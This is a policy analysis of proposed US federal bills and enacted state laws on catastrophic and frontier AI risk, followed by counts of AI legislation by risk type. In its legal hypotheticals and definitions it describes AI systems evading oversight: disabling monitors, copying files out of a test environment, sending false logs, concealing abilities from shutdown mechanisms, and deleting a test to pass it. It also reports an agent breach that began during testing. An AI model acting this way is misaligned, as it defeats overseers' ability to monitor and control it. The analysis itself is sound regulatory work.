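### Four proposals compared

The proposals below differ most in *when* the government could act. The entry for the FRONTIER Act follows the text of July 2026.

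| Proposal | What would trigger government action | Main duty on developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk", before any harm | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents | Commerce Secretary, for limited periods |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Keep the ability to shut a system down, report incidents | Homeland Security Secretary |
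| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system's capabilities | Do not build superintelligence, pause advanced development | A new federal agency |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | A model that the government considers unsafe | Show reasonable care to prevent harm | The government, possibly through federal courts |

None of the four mentions extinction, judging by the bill texts, the sponsors' summary of the ban and press reports of the talks. The first three do mention loss of control or something close to it.

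### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The single-incident requirement excludes the gradual loss of control that the Singapore Consensus describes.

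Duties increase with the size of the company, as a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, sets out:

- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents and publish information on each new model's capabilities and risks.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
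- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The definition of a critical safety incident is better suited to early warnings than the EU's because it covers events that haven't hurt anyone. These include unauthorised copying of a model's parameters, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

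Under the bill, a verifier must treat safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test seems reasonable for ordinary products but is hard to apply to existential risk, because a private firm would have to weigh, say, faster drug development against a small chance of killing everyone, with no past cases from which to estimate that chance. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct, although a verifier that approves inadequate safeguards can lose its licence.

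The power to stop a model is in section 8. An emergency order would work roughly as follows:

1. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
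3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and which the Secretary can renew by making a fresh finding each time.

If both sides use all their time, the hearing ends on day 40, which leaves five days to issue the final order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

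The order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. This would settle whether US law applies to a model that a company trains and uses only in-house, a question the AI Act leaves open in Europe. An order would also apply by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes and renaming the model.

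The bill is less clear about how dangerous a model must be. It defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a risk that a model will contribute to harm. Read literally, this means that a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen poses an imminent risk from the day it has that ability, even if no terrorist is using it. A court might accept this reading, or it might give "imminent" its usual meaning of "about to cause harm". In that case, the power could come too late for a fast-moving pandemic.

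Another weakness is that officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less training computation, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU's threshold. The bill also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little about military AI.

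Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026). By December Trahan had produced a revised version, which would leave stronger state laws in place. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December, so it had lost its Republican lead sponsor.

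### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is much narrower. It covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. It would have 15 days to report an incident.

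After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
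- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four require no casualties, so the government could respond to a warning sign before a disaster. The last is very broad, because a coding assistant that deletes a test to pass it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. This would be an extreme case of the loose definitions that Stix and colleagues found in their survey. The bill limits the consequences by requiring the government's response to be proportionate to the incident.

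The bill is weaker on misuse. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Secretary would have no power to act until someone used the model to kill people, because the model would not have violated instructions or concealed anything. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether answering a user's question was conduct that the developer did not intend.

The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that before the bill, an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems in a breach that began during such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the kind of breach that brought it attention.

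Its penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order. But, like an EU recall, a shutdown order could not reach copies outside the company's control.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Democrat Ted Lieu, who wrote the bill, introduced it with Republican Nathaniel Moran and wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. House Democrats elected Lieu that month to their fourth-highest post, which should help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

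### The superintelligence ban and the Senate talks

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to naming existential risk. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if everyone survived. The bill would ban developing and deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

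The summary's other definition of superintelligence is a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". As of late 2026, leading models arguably meet this definition, so the ban could cover products that millions of people use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes more specific criteria in the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation or keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. A ban based on these criteria would apply earlier than either House bill, because it would not require an incident or an imminent danger.

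Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the proposal on 3 September and, according to Crowell & Moring, introduced it in both houses that month. It has not become law, and a ban that pauses the whole frontier industry is harder to pass than a bill on audits or shutdown switches.

Three senior senators discussed a more moderate approach, a "duty of care" requiring AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test models. The negotiators also considered involving federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. They had not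 settled what "reasonable" meant, and the power to stop a model would depend heavily on what a court accepted as evidence for a disaster that had never happened.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. They were still negotiating days later. Hashim and colleagues surveyed Congress on 4 December and counted three serious frontier AI bills, none of which was a joint bill from these three senators.

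The three were the revised FRONTIER Act and two proposals from that week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

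### What the new Congress could change

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Lau and colleagues give the party at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate.

With these majorities, Democrats can hold hearings and bring bills to a vote, but they can't make law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Reuters interpreted Trump's remarks in September as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules.

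Some Republicans may well support a bill. Moran backs the kill switch, Celeste Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without losing the AI race. Democrats have yet to agree among themselves. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill, and Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on data centres, workers and civil rights as well as frontier safety.

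Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework. That could make Trump more likely to sign them. It would also tie any rules on catastrophic risk to a list of topics that starts with children and electricity bills. Negotiators short of time could then settle for the parts both sides already agree on.

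## What state laws require of frontier developers

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. California passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which its governor signed a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse most of SB 53's wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three as sharing one core template.

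As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then a narrower, renegotiated text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

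| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
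| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Express power to stop a dangerous model | No | No | No |

### What counts as a catastrophe

All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and their definition closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

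Illinois's statute sets the damage figure at $1 billion, the same as in the other two states. One news report mistakenly gave it as $1 million, perhaps because that is the maximum penalty for a first violation.

The casualty figure includes serious injuries, so an accident that put 51 people in hospital and killed none could qualify. A purely financial crime could also qualify, because "property" includes intangible property. An unsupervised AI agent that stole $1.1 billion from bank accounts would have caused a catastrophe under these laws. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, however large.

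The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook's account of how a nerve agent works therefore poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but one that works out why a particular attempt to make the agent failed probably does, because a textbook wouldn't contain that explanation. Like the FRONTIER Act, the laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

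The laws cover loss of control but do not define it. They refer to a model "evading the control" of its developer in one place and to "loss of control" in another, and leave courts to decide how far a model must depart from its developer's instructions to qualify. The casualty and damage thresholds do, though, exclude minor malfunctions from the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Which companies the laws cover

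A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company that further trains an existing model can cross the threshold even if its own training uses less than that.

Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Smaller developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model when they release it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

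The consequences for a smaller developer that ignores these duties are less clear, because the main penalty section in each law mentions only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under that section. Few models have crossed the threshold so far, but training costs are falling.

None of the three laws lets officials lower the compute threshold on their own. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to adopt them. New York's new office can make rules and add reporting requirements, which is more than California's agencies can do.

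### Safety frameworks

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Those internal risks expressly include a model getting around the company's oversight.

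The laws require a company to follow its own framework, but they set no minimum standard for what the framework must contain. Suppose tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent. A company would break the law by releasing the model if its framework forbids release in that situation, but not if its framework promises only closer monitoring of users and the company does that monitoring. More cautious companies therefore take on stricter legal duties, which gives every company some reason to promise less.

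Publication discourages weak frameworks, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare and criticise them. However, companies can revise their frameworks, and a developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently relax a threshold and release a model weeks before disclosing or justifying the change.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, which may not apply to a model that a company trains in California and uses only for its own research.

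Illinois delays its framework requirement until 2028, but this should make little practical difference because covered companies will generally already need a framework for California.

### Audits and the people who do them

Of the three states, only Illinois requires companies to hire an outside auditor. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire one every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

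The audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. An auditor would therefore check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether senior staff had the authority to act on the results. The auditor does not have to judge whether the tests were adequate or whether the model is safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require a licensed verifier to assess the safeguards themselves at the largest companies.

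An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. That requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53*, a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that AI models need more oversight as the public learns of the risks they could pose to humanity.

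According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), McNerney's law does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI model. But in a lawsuit over harm from AI, a court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence, so a company that expects to be sued may think an audit worth paying for. The two laws could help Illinois by increasing the supply of competent auditors before its requirement begins.

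Newsom has also issued Executive Order N-9-26. A governor's order directs state agencies. Outside a declared emergency, it cannot by itself place new duties on private developers, so developers' cooperation is voluntary unless another law or a contract with the state requires it.

### Whistleblowers

Only a few employees at each company are the first to know much of the information these laws depend on. Under SB 53, staff who work on critical safety incidents can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and a frontier developer may not silence them or punish them for reporting. This protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous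 internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover foundation models, a broader category than frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be protected when raising concerns about a biology model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even though the company has no duty to report an incident with it. The main gap is that the protections cover only employees responsible for safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem but has no such responsibility must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

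Illinois's bill has whistleblower protections similar to California's and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients of reports. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly does not include California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general employment law.

Connecticut also has a whistleblower provision for AI. Such a rule restricts what an employer can do to someone who speaks up. It leaves the decision to speak up to the employee and does not, by itself, require a company to test its models or report what it finds.

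### Penalties

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt it more than the fine.

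New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the state doesn't examine the model before accepting it, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

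### A test that goes wrong

To see how the incident rules would work, suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model on an ordinary programming task. The model disables the software that monitors it and copies files to a server outside the test environment. Engineers notice, delete the copies and confirm that nobody was hurt.

Whether the company must tell anyone depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three laws. Most of the definition requires actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but there was none here. None of these provisions would apply even if the copied files included the model's parameters.

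One provision doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under these conditions:

1. *The model must have deceived the developer.* If it sent false activity logs while the monitor was off, it did. If it openly switched off a program that it had permission to switch off, the company's lawyers could argue that it deceived no one.
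2. *The behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.* An ordinary programming task meets this condition. A test that deliberately tempts the model to escape does not.
3. *The manner of the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Copying parameters or passwords would be strong evidence of that, and copying a few temporary files would be weak evidence.

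The company is the first to judge all three, and it has an obvious interest in finding that one of them fails. If it concludes at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March that all of them hold, it must report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. New York's office would have the same deadline, and California's Office of Emergency Services would have to hear by 16 March. (An imminent risk of death or serious injury would shorten the deadline to 24 hours in every state, with the report going to a suitable authority such as the police.)

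New York might not get a report, because its act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model that engineers in San Francisco trained and tested on computers in Texas isn't covered until the company releases or uses it in New York.

If the incident does not meet every condition, the state may still learn of it from an employee or, up to three months later, from the summary of internal-use risks. The EU's code of practice and the FRONTIER Act would cover more such cases, because both include unauthorised copying of a model's parameters even if nobody is hurt.

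Under these laws, no state agency could order the company to stop using the model. Officials would review the report and could pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public would not see the report, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but it would contribute to an anonymised annual summary. An attorney general might seek an injunction under another state law, but would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous enough to halt even though it had hurt no one.

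The framework gives the state some indirect influence. If the company had promised in its framework to suspend any model that disables its monitoring, continuing the tests would be a violation, punishable in California by a fine of up to $1 million. The company could still pay the fine and keep the model running.

### Room for a federal law

All three states allow for possible rules from Congress or a federal agency. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies the state's incident rules. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its entire act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

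SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A federal agency that wanted secrecy about a model built for it could therefore write contract terms that override parts of the state law.

### Fifty casualties or eight billion

The operative sections of these laws don't mention extinction or existential risk, but they cover extinction by implication because the definition sets a minimum number of casualties and no maximum. For example, a model that helped someone release a pathogen that killed everyone would have contributed to more than 50 deaths, which meets the minimum.

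The omission makes no difference to much of what developers must do, because largely the same tests and safeguards apply whether a pathogen could kill 51 people or everyone. A law that covered only extinction would probably work worse, since a company could claim that almost any model was incapable of causing it.

The omission matters more when a company decides how much safety is enough. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. If the disaster would kill 60 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.06. If it would kill all eight billion people, the expected number is eight million, not counting future generations. The laws place both disasters in one category and don't require stronger safeguards or a larger margin of safety for the second. The legislative findings of SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable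 risks", but that phrase states the legislature's intent and creates no separate duty.

A developer could also argue that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is not a "material" risk and leave it out of its assessments, even though that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A court might reply that the size of the harm makes even a small probability material. The statutes do not settle the question, and the developer's estimate of the probability would be hard to disprove.

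Some existential catastrophes might not meet the definition. The single-incident requirement excludes a gradual loss of control, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. The definition would also exclude a permanent takeover that caused neither mass casualties nor property losses above $1 billion. A developer's duty to assess catastrophic risk would not cover either scenario unless the developer chose to include it in its own framework.

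## What counts of laws show about which harms dominate

California's and New York's frontier laws were two of more than 140 AI laws that US states enacted in 2025. Laws on catastrophic risk are therefore rare, but the rest don't necessarily concern privacy and misinformation. Several groups have sorted AI laws and bills by topic, and none found privacy to be the most common. Misinformation's rank is harder to determine because it depends heavily on whether laws against sexual deepfakes count as laws about misinformation.

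### How a language model sorted the documents

The largest count comes from researchers at MIT and at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET runs AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, executive orders and standards. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes the archive. MIT supplied a list of 24 risks, which it had condensed from more than 1,700 in 74 earlier classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines each one.

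Checking some 950 documents against 24 risks takes more than 20,000 judgments, so the team used a language model. According to CSET, they first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, and an update in April 2026 brought the total to more than 1,000 documents.

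In the current version, the model gives each document a score for each risk:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures against it;
- 3 if it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

The document has to address the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an oversight board should not score for "governance failure" unless it explains how such a board might fail.

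The model often misclassified documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that nobody should rely on that category's high count. The Initiative also found that the model tends to label documents as covering a risk when they only use the language of governance. A systematic check of the model's accuracy is still under way.

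The tool sorted a thousand documents after a small test on six. Mistakes also matter more for rare topics, because ten wrong classifications would change a count of 332 by 3% but a count of 38 by more than a quarter.

### What 684 federal documents mention

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (September 2026), Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues used these scores to study 684 US federal documents. Each had its last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include both enacted laws and bills that never passed, so the counts measure what federal lawmakers and officials wrote about rather than what is legally binding.

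The table gives their counts for ten of the 24 risks. The percentages in the third column do not add up to 100 because one document can mention several risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures | Share of mentions with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Unreliable or incapable AI | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
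| Competitive races | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27.5% |
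| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |

Privacy is a common topic in these documents, but not the dominant one. Roughly one in four mentions it, while almost half mention security flaws that let attackers break into or manipulate AI systems. The two topics overlap, since MIT's definition of a security flaw includes flaws that lead to privacy breaches.

The high count for competitive races may be inflated. The category is meant to cover the danger that rivals rush out unsafe systems, but a model that over-credits documents could easily count a bill about beating China. Fewer than one in six of the documents counted in this category contain detailed measures.

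The counts for misinformation and mass harm are closer than critics usually imply. But each topic is spread over several of MIT's categories, so adding them up would count some documents twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), whose expert panel Hung and colleagues also used, explains how two of these categories overlap. "Weapons" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own conduct. An AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both.

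The published totals still allow a range:

- *Mass harm.* If every document on weapons also mentions dangerous capabilities, 123 documents cover at least one of the two. If none does, the figure is 112 + 123 = 235. The share is therefore between 18% and 34%.
- *Misinformation.* The relevant categories are disinformation and surveillance (130 documents), false information (91) and a smaller one on the loss of a shared reality (41). By the same reasoning, between 130 and 262 documents cover at least one, or 19% to 38%.

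These ranges overlap too much for the totals to show which of the two topics federal documents mention more often. The misinformation range is also inflated because it includes documents that are only about surveillance. Privacy and misinformation together could reach 65% of documents only if no document mentioned more than one of the four categories involved, which is very unlikely.

### Mentions and detailed measures

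A mention can be a single sentence in a preamble, so the number of documents with detailed measures is more informative. Forty-eight documents have detailed measures on weapons and mass harm, the same number as on privacy. Fewer documents mention weapons and mass harm, so the share of those with detailed measures is much higher, at 43% against 26% for privacy. Of the 24 risks, only toxic content and lack of transparency have a higher share.

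Hung and colleagues suggest that risks already established in regulation, such as privacy and system security, get more mentions and more operational detail. Their figures support the claim about mentions better than the claim about detail. Security flaws are the most mentioned risk, but only 22% of the documents that mention them go into detail.

The MIT category closest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with those of people, which includes systems that seek power or copy themselves. Only 38 documents mention it, and ten, or 1.5% of the collection, contain detailed measures. The complaint that federal lawmakers neglect existential risk is better supported for uncontrolled AI than for AI-assisted weapons.

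Not all of the 48 detailed documents on weapons and mass harm are laws that protect the public from a catastrophe, because the category includes ordinary malware and autonomous weapons. Many of these measures may be instructions to the armed forces, since 415 of the 684 documents deal with national security in some way. The category can therefore score high for detail without any federal statute that makes AI developers test for catastrophic risk. The collection ends in January 2026, before members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the year's other bills on catastrophic AI risk.

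The figure of 112 for weapons and mass harm may also be wrong, because Hung and colleagues appear to have swapped two descriptions in their appendix. Category 4.2 has the label "fraud" but a description about weapons, and category 4.3 has the reverse. If the descriptions are right and the labels wrong, 160 documents mention weapons and 112 mention fraud.

The labels are probably right. They match the definitions on MIT's website, and the body of the study treats 4.2 as fraud when it discusses banks. The mix-up may come from *The AI risk repository* (2024), an earlier account of MIT's list, which numbered the two categories the other way round. If the labels are wrong, weapons and mass harm would rise to 23% of documents, ahead of disinformation, which would weaken the claim that federal documents ignore mass harm.

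### State laws in 2025

The states have passed many more AI laws than Congress. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, counted 1,208 state AI bills that year, of which 144 became law, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024.

Of the 144 laws, 67 (47%) restrict the making or sharing of deepfakes, a larger share than any topic has in the other state counts. Deepfake laws deal with at least two different harms, so this share doesn't show that misinformation dominates state law.

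A sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts even if every viewer knows that it is fake. A label reading "made with AI" would do little for a teenager whose classmates are passing around a fake nude picture of her. What is wrong with the image is that she never consented to it, which makes the law against it closer to privacy or harassment law. An election deepfake works by deceiving voters about what a candidate said or did, so a clear label can remove much of the harm. Only laws of this second sort are mainly about misinformation. (Some videos are both, such as a fake sex tape of a candidate released the week before a vote.)

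MIT's list also separates sexual imagery from misinformation. It places humiliating or sexual imagery with fraud and targeted manipulation, and child sexual abuse material with toxic content.

MultiState's published summary does not separate the 67 laws into those on sexual deepfakes and those on election deepfakes, so the share of 2025 laws that are mainly about misinformation could be anywhere from very small to almost half. There is some reason to expect sexual deepfakes to be prominent. Congress's TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's new ban both target sexual images, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) lists nonconsensual sexual imagery among the topics on which both Republican and Democratic states increasingly legislate.

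Only 28 of the 144 laws contain mandates for the private sector, and most of those apply to a particular industry or use. The frontier laws of California and New York make up 1.4% of all the laws but about 7% of those with private-sector mandates. Both shares are small, but the second is the fairer comparison when the question is what companies have to do.

### What a different set of categories shows

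A count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, gives an entirely different picture of the same year. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills from 42 states that could affect how companies develop or use AI. These were the largest categories:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated decisions and other high-risk AI | 11.7% |
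| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |

Privacy accounted for 1.7% of the bills, less than "AI safety" (5.4%) or "frontier and foundation models" (2.9%). A privacy organisation is unlikely to have overlooked privacy bills. The figure is probably low because Gluck and colleagues categorised bills by their main focus, and privacy provisions often sit inside bills about something else. For example, a chatbot bill that also limits what the company may do with a user's conversations counts as a chatbot bill.

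The Forum's report has no category for deepfakes. It leaves out election bills and changes to criminal law because these rarely create duties for companies, which removes many of the laws that dominate MultiState's count. The counts differ because MultiState wanted to know what states were doing about AI, while the Forum wanted to know what companies would have to comply with.

The Forum's count includes misinformation under generative AI. Most of the generative AI bills were about labelling AI-made content or recording where it came from, partly in response to fears of deception. If all of them counted as misinformation bills, misinformation would make up about 11% of the total, which is more than AI safety and frontier models combined but far from dominant.

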